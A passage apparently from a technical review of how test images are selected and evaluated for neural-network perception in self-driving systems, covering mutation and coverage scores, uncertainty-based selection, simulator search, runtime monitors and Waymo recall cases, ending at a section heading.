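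The curve is necessary because a mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to 20% of the faults for one network and 80% for another. A fixed target, such as a score of at least 0.8, would therefore make no sense across projects.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried the method on eight combinations of network and image collection, from digits to ImageNet, with between 191 and 3,118 faults each. With the mutation score, predictions for new test data had a root mean square error of 9 percentage points. The error was 17 points with distance-based surprise coverage and 18 points with input distribution coverage, which resembles k-projection coverage but uses image features that a network has learned instead of labelled conditions. Likelihood-based surprise coverage was much worse, and for two networks the datasets detected roughly eight times as many faults as predicted.

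On the training data, the correlation between the scores and the share of faults detected was at least 0.98. This was true even for surprise coverage, which had almost no relation to the same kind of faults in the earlier experiment. The most likely reason is that Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared sets of equal size, whereas TEASMA's subsets vary in size and detect anywhere from almost none of the faults to nearly all of them.

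Suppose a network has 100 faults, each of which causes a failure on one image in 1,000. A random set of 100 images would detect about ten of them, a set of 1,000 about 63 and a set of 3,000 about 95. Any score that grows with the dataset would closely track these counts. Sets of 1,000 images would usually differ much less from one another, and nearly all would detect between 54 and 73 faults. A score can therefore correlate almost perfectly with the number of faults found when datasets vary in size, but only weakly when they are all the same size.

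Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared four scores but did not include the number of images, which is trivial to calculate and might have predicted the share of faults found quite well. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the more computationally demanding scores add. TEASMA could still help a team decide whether to collect more data of the same kind, but it gives little support to the idea that, for a fixed budget, the dataset with the higher score is better.

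A more serious limitation for safety is that the method defines faults as clusters of errors on the training data, so it assumes that test and training images come from similar conditions. If the training data contains no fog, no cluster will represent fog, and a test dataset without fog can still receive an excellent prediction. The method also needs a network that makes mistakes on its training data. One of the networks in the earlier study got only 151 of 73,257 training images wrong, which would leave few errors to group.

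How well a score predicts the faults found also depends on its formula. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues got their best results by counting mutants separately for each class. For a detector whose only class is "pedestrian", this formula is identical to the plain mutation score, which had a correlation of between 0.45 and 0.92 with the share of faults found. The score based on the average image had a correlation of less than 0.1, which is too weak to be useful.

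### Whether mutants resemble real faults

Researchers justify mutation testing for ordinary software by pointing out that tests which expose small artificial changes to a program also tend to expose programmers' real mistakes. TEASMA's mutants are made by altering a finished network, for example by shuffling its weights, which developers wouldn't do by accident. Most real mistakes in machine learning occur earlier. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, locate them in the data, the training program or the software library it uses. For instance, a developer might mislabel some images or stop the training too soon.

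The tool DeepCrime imitates real mistakes more closely. It offers 24 kinds of change to the training data or training program, based on studies of faults that developers had made, and retrains the network after each change. For a small network on MNIST, an analysis with DeepCrime took more than 123 hours, compared with less than 49 minutes for mutants made from the finished network. Repeated training would be impractical for many teams with a large pedestrian detector.

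Abbasishahkoo and colleagues accept that their mutants are not realistic, but argue that the mutants only need to predict how many faults a dataset detects. That is fair for the faults they counted, but those were clusters of errors from one network, not known mistakes by developers. A more direct test would be to make a mistake on purpose, such as leaving all construction workers out of the training images, and check whether datasets with higher scores are more likely to reveal it. Researchers would then know the cause of the fault instead of having to infer it from clusters.

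It is also doubtful how far any of these results apply to cameras on cars and trains. Of the 89 papers in the survey by Guo and colleagues, 64 used MNIST. Recognising a centred digit is much simpler than finding an unknown number of people in a street, where a failure can be a missed person, a badly placed bounding box or a false alarm.

### Defect classes that the scores could address

Step 1 of Sahu and Carlan's process requires a defect class for every data metric. Neuron coverage and neuron k-projection coverage are the hardest metrics to justify including in that step, because a missing neuron pattern does not correspond to anything a crew could photograph, and the evidence that filling such gaps exposes faults in natural images is poor.

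Surprise adequacy is suited to finding failures on inputs unlike the training data. A team could rank new recordings by surprise and have people review the most unfamiliar ones, which might show a type of vehicle or weather that nobody had listed. The score is less suited to finding errors on ordinary-looking images, which may explain why surprise coverage responded to adversarial images but hardly at all to natural errors.

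Geometric diversity can help detect when many images in a dataset show nearly the same thing. Before labeling any frames, a team could use it to find that 500 frames from one drive contain less variety than 500 from 50 drives. The score is best used to compare sets of equal size and, because the correlation is weak, as one consideration among several. *DeepGD* (2023), from the same research group, combines geometric diversity with the network's uncertainty to choose test images.

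The mutation score seems most useful for fragile decisions, where a slight change to the network changes its answer. Images that expose many mutants probably lie close to the border between two classes and would make good candidates for labelling. But a network can also be confidently wrong in cases where most of its mutants would give the same wrong answer.

A team can use a list of labelled conditions to find out which ones are missing from its images, but it can't do this with any of these scores. If the team has no pictures of fog, a low diversity score may suggest that something is missing, but it won't show that the missing condition is fog.

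## Experiments comparing random, guided and structured selection

A score that poorly measures the adequacy of a whole dataset may still help a team decide which images to label first. Researchers test this by giving several selection methods the same budget and counting the failures or faults each one finds, usually with random selection as the baseline.

### Keeping tests apart

Adaptive random testing adds very little guidance to random testing. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, start from the observation that in numerical programs, the inputs that trigger a fault often lie next to one another, in a block or a strip. If a test passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be somewhere else. The method works like this:

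1. Run one random test.
2. Generate a few random candidates for the next test.
3. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate with the greatest distance, discard the others and go back to step 2.

On 12 programs with planted errors, this usually took 30% to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

Chen and Merkel proved in 2008 that, without information about where the failures are, no method can save more than half of the tests that random testing needs to find a failure. Suppose a program fails on 1% of its inputs, which form a single block, and the tester knows the block's size and shape but not its position. The tester can lay out a grid of 100 tests so that exactly one falls inside the block. Running them in arbitrary order will reveal the failure after about 50 tests on average, compared with 100 for random testing.

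Applying the method to images requires a suitable distance measure. Two photographs of the same street from slightly different angles may differ in nearly every pixel, yet a detector will probably treat them alike. Chen and colleagues suggest counting the categories in which two inputs differ. Suppose a team has tested its pedestrian detector on a near pedestrian in fog by day and on another in clear weather at night. A near pedestrian in fog at night differs from each in only one category, but a distant pedestrian in rain at dusk differs from each in three, so the team would test the distant pedestrian next. With this measure, adaptive random testing resembles the search for gaps in a coverage grid.

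### Choosing images on which the network is unsure

The network's own output contains some information about where it fails. A classifier assigns a probability to every class, and it is more likely to be wrong if no class stands out. *DeepGini* (2019) therefore ranks images by

ξ = 1 − Σ p²,

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all classes. Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a post. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. If they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.04. People would label the first image before the second.

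A simpler score, MaxP, is one minus the largest probability, which gives 0.5 and 0.02 for these two images. A replication, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), confirmed that DeepGini outperformed the methods in the original comparison, but found that MaxP did about as well as DeepGini. With only two classes, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", DeepGini and MaxP always rank images identically.

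Both scores miss confident errors. If a network classifies a construction worker as a post with 98% confidence, the image goes to the bottom of the list. A detector that misses a pedestrian also reports no box and therefore no probability. To find these cases, a team would have to look at the candidate boxes that fell just short of the reporting threshold.

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, select test images using the outputs of neurons inside the network. They rotate, blur or rescale each image slightly, add up how much the neurons' outputs change, and select the images with the largest totals. In one experiment with handwritten digits, they selected 5% of a pool of altered images, and the network misclassified 81.8% of those, about 20% more than with competing methods. They call this share the fault detection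 rate, but it counts every misclassified image separately, even when many errors have the same cause.

### DeepGD at equal budgets

*DeepGD* describes a method intended to avoid such repetition. It looks for a set of images on which the network is unsure, measured by the average DeepGini score, and which also differ from one another, measured by geometric diversity. There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 images out of 10,000, so no computer can try them all. DeepGD instead uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary search algorithm that improves a population of solutions over many generations:

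1. Draw 700 random sets of images.
2. Sort the images in each set by uncertainty, then form new sets by joining the most uncertain images from one set with those from another.
3. In most of the new sets, replace 1% of the images with random ones, choosing images that have low uncertainty and add little variety.
4. Keep the sets with the best fitness, in this case uncertainty and diversity, and repeat for 300 generations.

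The search produces several sets, called a Pareto front, each of which is a best available compromise between the two aims. DeepGD picks the set closest to the best value of both measures.

The researchers tested DeepGD on six combinations of network and image collection, covering digits, clothes, house numbers and small photographs. They treated clusters of similar errors as faults, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. For each method, they divided the number of faults found by the largest number possible with that budget. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

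| Method | 100 images | 300 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGD | 47% | 58% | 72% |
| MaxP | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| DeepGini | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| Distance-based surprise | 30% | 43% | 56% |
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 14% | 24% | 31% |
| Random | 12% | 21% | 31% |

Selecting images by neuron coverage was hardly better than selecting them at random, while selecting by uncertainty was far better. Across the six combinations, 100 images chosen by DeepGD exposed about 280 faults, and 500 random images exposed slightly fewer.

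DeepGD never led MaxP by more than five percentage points, and the two methods tied in two cases. DeepGD measures diversity with the same image features that the researchers used to define the faults, which may explain some of this small lead. This overlap can't explain the large gap between MaxP and random selection, because MaxP doesn't use those features.

The result for random selection partly reflects how often these networks failed. They misclassified 12% to 17% of the test images, in part because the researchers deliberately trained some of them slightly less well than possible. A hundred random images therefore contained about 14 failures on average, which exposed 11 or 12 different faults. For a detector that fails 1% of the time, 100 random images would contain only about one failure. Guidance would be even more valuable for such a detector if uncertainty remained as informative,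 but these experiments don't test that.

DeepGD also takes a lot of computing time. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) describes a faster successor, SETS, which divides the candidates into groups and picks the best image from each group instead of comparing all the candidates at every step. But according to *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), the time SETS needs still rises sharply with the number of images to label. A team would have good reason to try MaxP first, given how well it performs.

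### Other ways of counting faults and other tasks

The ranking of methods can change with the definition of a fault. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) defines a type of fault by the correct and the wrong answer, such as a 7 that the network reads as a 1, so ten digits allow 90 types. Two methods based on surprise found the greatest variety of faults, ahead of the paper's own method. In the DeepGD experiments, however, surprise did clearly worse than uncertainty. The 2025 experiments used images altered to fool the network, which surprise is known to respond to. The definition would be little use for a pedestrian detector, which has only two types of error under it, missed pedestrians and false alarms.

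Some methods combine guided and random selection. One of the 15 that Zhang and colleagues compared selects images the network is uncertain about from those resembling the training data, and random images from the rest. This division is sensible because a network's probabilities are least reliable on unfamiliar images.

Street scenes are harder to rank than digits because each image may contain many objects. *Single-Pass Object-Focused Data Selection* (2024) reports that existing selection methods did not consistently beat random selection for object detection and segmentation. Its own method, which compares individual objects instead of whole images, did better. These experiments were about choosing training images, and the images that best improve a detector are not necessarily the ones that best expose its failures. Still, the results suggest that a method that works on digits may not work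 on traffic.

### Searching a simulator for failures

In a simulator, a team can create dangerous situations instead of looking for them in recordings. Evolutionary search seems well suited to this, because the simulator can score each situation and the search can then vary the most dangerous ones. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) compared it with random search on an industrial driverless parking system.

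In the scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle and crosses the car's path. The search varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. It used two fitness functions. One measured how close the car came to the pedestrian, with more weight on pedestrians in front of the car, and the other measured the car's speed at that point. NSGA-II ran 50 generations of 40 situations each, and random search was given the same number of simulations, 2,000.

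To find out where the failures were, Sorokin and colleagues also simulated a regular grid of 15,625 situations. They used three definitions of failure, which differed in how close and how fast the car had to be. They measured the distance from each failure on the grid to the nearest failure the search had found, then averaged these distances. A low average means the search found failures throughout the region where the system fails. The table shows the averages over ten runs for search methods including OMOPSO, which imitates a swarm, and a variant of NSGA-II that rewards differences from earlier tests.

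| Definition of failure | Grid points that failed | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random search covered the failures best under every definition, although it found far fewer. In one run with the loose definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89, but those from NSGA-II lay close together. NSGA-II also found its first failure sooner. Under the strict definition, it took 3.4 iterations on average, compared with 10 for random search.

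The researchers repeated the experiment with a digit classifier, bending the strokes of 20 handwritten fives. Across both systems, random search was significantly better than NSGA-II and OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was NSGA-II on the parking system under the strict definition, where the difference was not significant. The paper's introduction also reports a tie under the medium definition, but the statistical tests show a clear difference. Rewarding diversity closed about half the gap between NSGA-II and random search on average, but never put NSGA-II ahead.

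Sorokin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. A search with two fitness functions converges on the best compromises between them, such as the closest encounter at each speed. These compromises form a line, which cannot cover a region with more dimensions. But this argument applies only to the search's final result, while the experiments counted every failure found along the way, so the measurements are more convincing than the theory.

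The result may not extend to larger problems. With only three variables, 2,000 random points fill the space fairly densely, like a grid with 12 or 13 values per variable. With 20 variables, even two values each would produce over a million combinations. The failures were also fairly common. If the system failed in only one situation in 100,000, 2,000 random simulations would have a 2% chance of finding a failure. Random search's advantage shrank as failures became rarer. NSGA-II's average distance was about three times random search's under the loose definition and 1.6 times under the strict one.

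Earlier driving studies also disagree. According to Sorokin and colleagues, Humeniuk and colleagues found that random search produced more varied tests of a lane-keeping system than NSGA-II, while Ebadi and colleagues found that a genetic algorithm produced more varied failures of a driving system than random search. Neither study measured how much of the failure region the tests covered.

Pareto search does better when the goal is to find the best compromises. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of distortions that harm a model's performance most while changing the input least. The experiment measured how quickly each method found all the best compromises, on a scale where 1 means immediately. TESTNAV scored 0.704, a search that always moved to the best neighbouring combination scored 0.557, and random search scored 0.510. A team that wants to find a severe failure quickly should therefore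 consider evolutionary search, while a team that wants to know the range of situations in which its system fails should also run random tests.

### Random tests, manual tests and user reports

Sahu and Carlan present their process as a complement to random testing, which makes sense only if the two find different faults. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary software. *Finding Faults*, by Ciupa, Pretschner, Meyer and colleagues, compared the faults found by random tests, manual tests and users.

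One experiment used programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers write contracts that state what must be true before and after a routine runs. A tool can check these contracts to recognise many failures automatically. The experiment's tool, AutoTest, found 165 faults in 39 classes (units of code) from a widely used library. About 62% of these faults were in the contracts, whereas 64% of the 28 relevant reports that users had submitted over almost three years concerned the code itself.

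AutoTest found 268 faults in the classes that users had complained about, but users had reported only four of them. Of the other 264, 183 came from three classes that handle files and may not be real faults. AutoTest also missed 21 faults that users had found. In the larger run, about 30% of the 165 faults involved extreme values, such as the largest possible integer, and users had reported none of these. Users did report four infinite loops, which AutoTest could not identify because it can't distinguish them from slow calculations.

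In the comparison with human testers, 13 students spent two hours testing three classes, two of which contained planted faults. Together, they found 14 faults. AutoTest found nine of these and two others. Ciupa and colleagues conclude that AutoTest detected almost all the faults that people did. This seems overstated, because it missed five, including three that most of the students found.

A follow-up, *On the number and nature of faults found by random testing*, analysed more than six million failures from 1,215 hours of random tests. It again found that none of the three techniques made another unnecessary, and concluded that the number of faults alone is too coarse a measure for comparing them.

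This supports using several methods, but it doesn't show that defect-based and random testing complement each other. The students could test however they liked, and AutoTest was not purely random. It also drew inputs from a list of special values, which is itself a simple defect model and revealed many of the faults. Some of the differences also had nothing to do with the choice of inputs. For example, AutoTest may have triggered infinite loops without being able to recognise them as failures.

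### Whether generated images are still valid

Several of these methods alter images or create new ones, which raises the question of whether a failure on such an image counts. Coverage-guided fuzzing is a typical example. In the version that Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, the program works roughly as follows:

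1. Pick an existing image, preferably one that it has seldom used.
2. Choose a region of the image and change its contrast, brightness or sharpness.
3. Check that the image has not changed too much.
4. If the new image activates the network in new ways, keep it and continue altering it.

The search raised several kinds of neuron coverage by about 12% on a large network and 40% on small ones. Neuron coverage is a poor guide to faults in natural images, so these gains are weak evidence of how useful the new images are.

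Another weakness is that the check in step 3 can accept an image whose correct label has changed. The check allows pixels to change by any amount if only a small share of them change, and otherwise limits how much each pixel may change. If that share is 5%, up to 39 pixels in a 28 by 28 digit image can change completely. A white bar of 16 pixels across the top can turn a 1 into a 7, and if the network then answered "7", the program would record a failure although the network was right.

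Sorokin and colleagues took more precautions to keep their digits valid. They started only from images that the classifier recognised, moved the strokes by small amounts, limited how far the first altered digits could differ from the original, and reversed any movement that pushed a stroke out of the picture. They claim only that these measures reduce the chance of an invalid digit.

If a component rarely fails, even a few invalid images can account for most of its apparent failures. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images of pedestrians, and in 50 of them nobody could recognise a person. If the detector misses 19 of the 950 valid pedestrians (2%) and all 50 invalid ones, it appears to fail 69 times, but 72% of those failures are meaningless. A guided search makes this worse because it looks for images on which the detector fails, and images without a recognisable pedestrian easily cause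 failures. A person can check 69 apparent failures in a few minutes, so there is little excuse for reporting them unchecked.

Another way to keep images realistic is to generate them with a second network. SINVAD, one of the methods that Li and colleagues review, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and learns to turn such lists back into images. SINVAD searches through these numbers instead of individual pixels, so its results tend to resemble the training data. A team could also divide each number into ranges and generate images that cover all pairs of ranges, much as k-projection coverage does with labelled conditions. However, the numbers are not labelled with conditions such as "fog" or "night", and a generator trained without images of fog is unlikely to produce it. A generated image can also look realistic but not match its label.

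Simulators avoid wrong labels because the program sets the pedestrian's position, but the real system might not behave the same way. Each failure in the parking simulator has an exact car speed, a pedestrian speed and a starting time, so engineers could repeat it on a test track with a dummy. They can't do that with a photograph in which a program has blurred one corner. Repeating simulated failures would reveal which ones occur only in the simulator. It would not reveal failures that the simulator cannot produce, such as ghost braking for signposts and bushes, which SMIRK's simulated roads lacked.

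### When guidance helps

Guided selection found far more failures than random selection when the score used to choose inputs helped predict which ones would fail. Uncertainty helped predict failures for image classifiers, as did the failures of other models in the experiment with distorted photographs and questions. Neuron coverage did not help predict failures, and the images it selected exposed about as many faults as randomly chosen ones.

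Even with a good score, guided selection can be worse than random selection at finding some faults. Suppose a team has 10,000 recorded frames and can label 500. In 20 of the frames, the detector misses a construction worker and shows no sign of uncertainty. If the team labels the 500 most uncertain frames, it finds none of these failures. If it labels 500 random frames, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If it splits the budget equally, the chance is still about 40%, and it also labels the 250 most uncertain frames. If somebody has listed people in unusual clothing as a defect class, the team can search for such frames directly, and a few dozen labels may be enough.

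The DeepGD experiments and similar comparisons start from a fixed pool of images, so they show how to choose among recordings that a team already has. In Sahu and Carlan's process, uncertainty scores could help with Step 3. A team that has recorded 1,000 frames in fog could label the 100 with the highest uncertainty scores, together with a random sample to estimate the miss rate. The team would still need Step 2 to obtain the frames.

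None of these experiments compares the full four-step process with random collection. They test parts of it, mostly on small images of single objects, and leave out the cost of obtaining new data. Their results justify using uncertainty to decide what to label, but they don't show whether a team will find more of the dangerous faults by spending its budget on missing conditions instead of ordinary journeys.

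## Failures and new test data from systems in use

Selection methods can only pick from images that a team already has. A component in use also encounters situations that nobody listed beforehand, and a team can record these and turn them into test data. But someone has to notice the failures first, and images from the road are unlabeled. A runtime monitor can pick out some of the images that people should examine.

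### Comparing neuron patterns with the training data

Sahu and Carlan used a monitor that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, had proposed. It works like this:

1. After training, choose a layer close to the network's output. Record each neuron in it as 1 if its output is above zero and as 0 otherwise.
2. Run the training images through the network again. For each class, store the patterns of all the images that the network classifies correctly.
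3. In use, compare the pattern of each new image with the stored patterns for the class that the network has chosen.
4. Count the positions in which the new pattern differs from the nearest stored one. If the number exceeds a chosen tolerance, raise a warning.

Suppose the layer has six neurons, the stored patterns for "stop sign" are 110010 and 110011, and the tolerance is 1. An image with the pattern 010010 passes because it differs from the first stored pattern in only one position. An image with the pattern 001101 triggers a warning because it differs from the nearest stored pattern, 110011, in five positions.

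The storage method can handle about 200 neurons, so for larger layers Cheng and colleagues monitor only those that most influence the class. For stop signs, they monitored 21 of the 84 neurons in a layer. With a tolerance of 3, the monitor also accepts 1,561 other patterns for each one stored. It flags ordinary images if the tolerance is too low and accepts almost anything if it is too high.

Cheng and colleagues give their stop-sign results as percentages, which fit a set of 240 images:

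| Tolerance | Images flagged | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 (32.9%) | 8 (10%) |
| 1 | 36 (15.0%) | 7 (19%) |
| 2 | 17 (7.1%) | 7 (41%) |
| 3 | 11 (4.6%) | 6 (55%) |

Raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 avoided 68 warnings and lost only two of the errors. These numbers are small, though. If there were 11 flagged images, the 95% confidence interval for the last percentage is about 23% to 83%.

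A warning means that the pattern is new, but the answer may still be right. Even the lowest warning rate in the table, 4.6%, would be high for a car. At ten images a second, it would produce a warning about every two seconds on average, so a team would have to choose which flagged images to review.

Recording only on or off also discards information, since outputs of 0.1 and 40 both become 1. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) therefore describes monitors that use two bits per neuron to record which range its output falls in. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the number of differing bits then loses its physical meaning. If the codes for four ranges are 00, 01, 10 and 11, the neighbouring ranges 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in one.

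### The missing rejection rate

In Sahu and Carlan's study, the monitor lowered the miss rate in artificial snow from 32.6% to 7.9%, but the second figure covers only the images it let through. They don't report how many images it rejected, and the same 7.9% could describe very different monitors. For 1,000 snowy stop signs, of which the component misses 326, these are three of the possibilities:

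| Signs rejected | Signs let through | Missed among those let through | Recognised signs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 | 732 | 58 | 0 |
| 600 | 400 | 32 | 306 |
| 900 | 100 | 8 | 582 |

The first monitor is excellent, because it rejects only signs that the component would have missed. The third is nearly useless in snow. The true rejection rate must be at least 27%, because no monitor that rejected fewer signs could reach 7.9%.

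The benefit also depends on the car doing something safe after a rejection, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor. If it ignores the rejected signs, even the excellent monitor provides no benefit, because the 268 rejected and 58 missed signs add up to 326, the same total as before.

The monitor hardly helped against deliberately altered images. The share misread as stop signs was 25.8% without the monitor and about 22.5% among the images it let through. Rejecting images at random would have left the share unchanged.

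### From a warning to a regression test

Near misses are another source of test data. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) recommends counting anomalies and near misses because they can reveal new kinds of failure before anyone gets hurt. For known hazards, engineers can define a safety margin and record every time a car enters it, for example by coming too close to an object or braking very hard.

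Suppose a car brakes hard for a woman carrying a mattress across the road, and the recording shows that the detector found her only at 12 metres. Engineers would first check whether the scene lies within the operational design domain (ODD). If it does, they then need to classify the defect. Sahu and Carlan give "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data but still within the ODD, as an example of a defect class. That class is too broad to guide a camera crew. "Pedestrians mostly hidden by something they are carrying" would be more useful, whereas "people carrying mattresses" would cover little beyond the original incident.

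The team can then search old recordings for such people and stage scenes with boards, boxes and umbrellas. If the detector misses these pedestrians no more often than others, the incident was probably an isolated miss. If it misses them much more often, the team has confirmed a new defect class. The team can use some of the images for retraining and keep the rest for a regression test, which developers run on every later version to check that nothing has got worse. The retraining and test images should come from different scenes.

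A simulator can produce many variations of one recorded event. Dietterich describes AdvSim, which starts from a recorded drive and changes the paths of other vehicles. It then simulates what the car's laser scanner would have measured and keeps the variation with the worst outcome. This raised the number of collisions by 376%. After retraining on the new cases, the system still collided in 17.7% of them. Dietterich notes that collisions are much more common in such cases than in normal driving.

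### Failures that nothing flags

The cycle begins only if something draws attention to the failure. A network can give a wrong answer with high confidence while its neurons activate in a familiar pattern. Dietterich explains that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, and these may not separate new kinds of object from old ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on six of the ten classes in a collection of small photographs and showed it the other four. The network's features grouped many images from the new classes with those of the known classes, so a monitor relying on these features could not single them out. Dietterich expects networks trained on much broader data to do better, but says that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

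Missed pedestrians are especially hard to catch because the detector has chosen no class for the monitor to check. Cheng and colleagues suggest extending their method to detectors that divide the image into a grid. The monitor would then have to check the cells that the detector marks as empty to catch missed pedestrians.

The car may also fail to detect a near miss. In an example from Dietterich, a car has to stay at least two metres away from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, so the car's log shows that it kept its distance. To detect this near miss, the software would have to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

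A team can look for silent failures by reviewing a random sample of images that nothing flagged, but this takes a lot of work if failures are rare. Working backwards through recordings from each detection takes less work. A pedestrian first detected at 15 metres was often already visible at 30, so software can search the earlier frames for late detections. This search will not find people whom the system never detected.

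### School buses and a software update

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has had to report several failures in use to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These failures involve whole driving systems, so they don't directly measure how well a single component works, but they show how failures are discovered.

In one case, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but the failure appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior, and the system then sometimes classified the car as being in the way and needing to move.

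Waymo's monitoring detected an event on 22 September that the company only later identified as the first known case. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo sent the repaired software to the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Media reports, not data from the cars, prompted the federal investigation, as NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records.

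The cars did respond to the buses, so a larger collection of school bus photographs would probably not have exposed this failure. A suitable regression test would cover the whole encounter, until the bus has switched off its lights and pulled in its stop arm. The recall report does not mention whether Waymo had such a test.

A 2026 recall also concerned the car's response. On faster roads, a Waymo car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. Restricting the ODD in this way can prevent failures much sooner than collecting new data and retraining.

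### Repeated entries into closed freeway lanes

Construction zones were harder to deal with. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 times in spring 2026 when Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane.

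Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car down if it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the construction zone incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of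 troubling incidents* (2026).

Waymo then issued a further recall covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which involved a collision or injury. A second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already repaired that fault, but its only remedy so far for the closed-lane problem was to keep the cars off freeways.

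The public record does not show whether better test data would have prevented any of this. The recall report attributes the spring incidents to the system giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, not recognising the construction zone, or both. The first would be a fault in decision-making and the second probably one in perception, but the report does not specify which occurred in each incident. Its field for the cause is blank, and it does not mention test data.

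### Whether repairs reach the long tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has argued that fixing every problem found on the road may leave most of the risk in place, because rare situations form a long tail. Each one hardly ever occurs, but there are so many that together they matter.

| | Few common causes | Many rare causes |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of situation that cause a failure | 10 | 100,000 |
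| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100,000 km | Once in a billion km |
| Failures in the first million km | About 100 | About 100 |
| Share of risk in the kinds seen by then | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Share of risk in the kinds seen after 100 million km | Practically all | 9.5% |

If each repair fixes exactly one kind of failure, the first fleet soon becomes very safe, while the second hardly improves. At the start, engineers can't tell the fleets apart by failure rate alone, but they can by checking how often each kind of failure has occurred. Statisticians estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind as the share of failures so far whose kind has occurred only once. This share is close to zero for the first fleet and close to 100% for the second. The estimate depends on how engineers group the failures, so they should settle the categories before counting.

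The argument is weaker if repairs carry over to other situations. Retraining on people carrying mattresses may also help with people carrying doors, and a rule to slow down for any unidentified object covers objects nobody has thought of. Experiments are needed to determine how far repairs carry over.

The Waymo incidents don't fit the long-tail picture neatly, because lane closures are an ordinary part of freeway driving and the company already knew about the problem. They suggest instead that repairs may not work across a whole class of defects. Someone who counts ramp signs and cones as separate kinds of case might still see the incidents as the start of a long tail.

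It is also unclear how much the June update helped. There were 13 recorded entries in 38 days in spring and 11 incidents in 40 days in autumn, but comparing the rates would require the distance driven on freeways or, better still, the number of closures the cars passed. A team that wants to learn real frequencies from operation has to record uneventful encounters as well as failures.

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites. New problems can evidently keep turning up even when a fleet's crash rate is low. The crash rate does not show how much of the remaining risk comes from rare situations, and it leaves out the closed-lane incidents because they involved no crashes.

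A fleet's record also can't show how the cars would behave where they have not yet driven. More driving on the same routes may not help much. Cheng and colleagues point out in describing nn-dependability-kit that driving as many kilometres as possible can produce highly repetitive data. The freeway ban creates a similar gap. Waymo has to show that its cars detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely before they can return, but driverless trips on California's freeways can't supply that evidence while the ban lasts.

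## What developers report and what safety standards require

The public accounts of Waymo's recalls describe what the cars did wrong, but not how the company chose its test data. Interviews with engineers at other companies give some idea of how developers choose it, and safety standards set out what they should consider.

### Deciding what the data should contain

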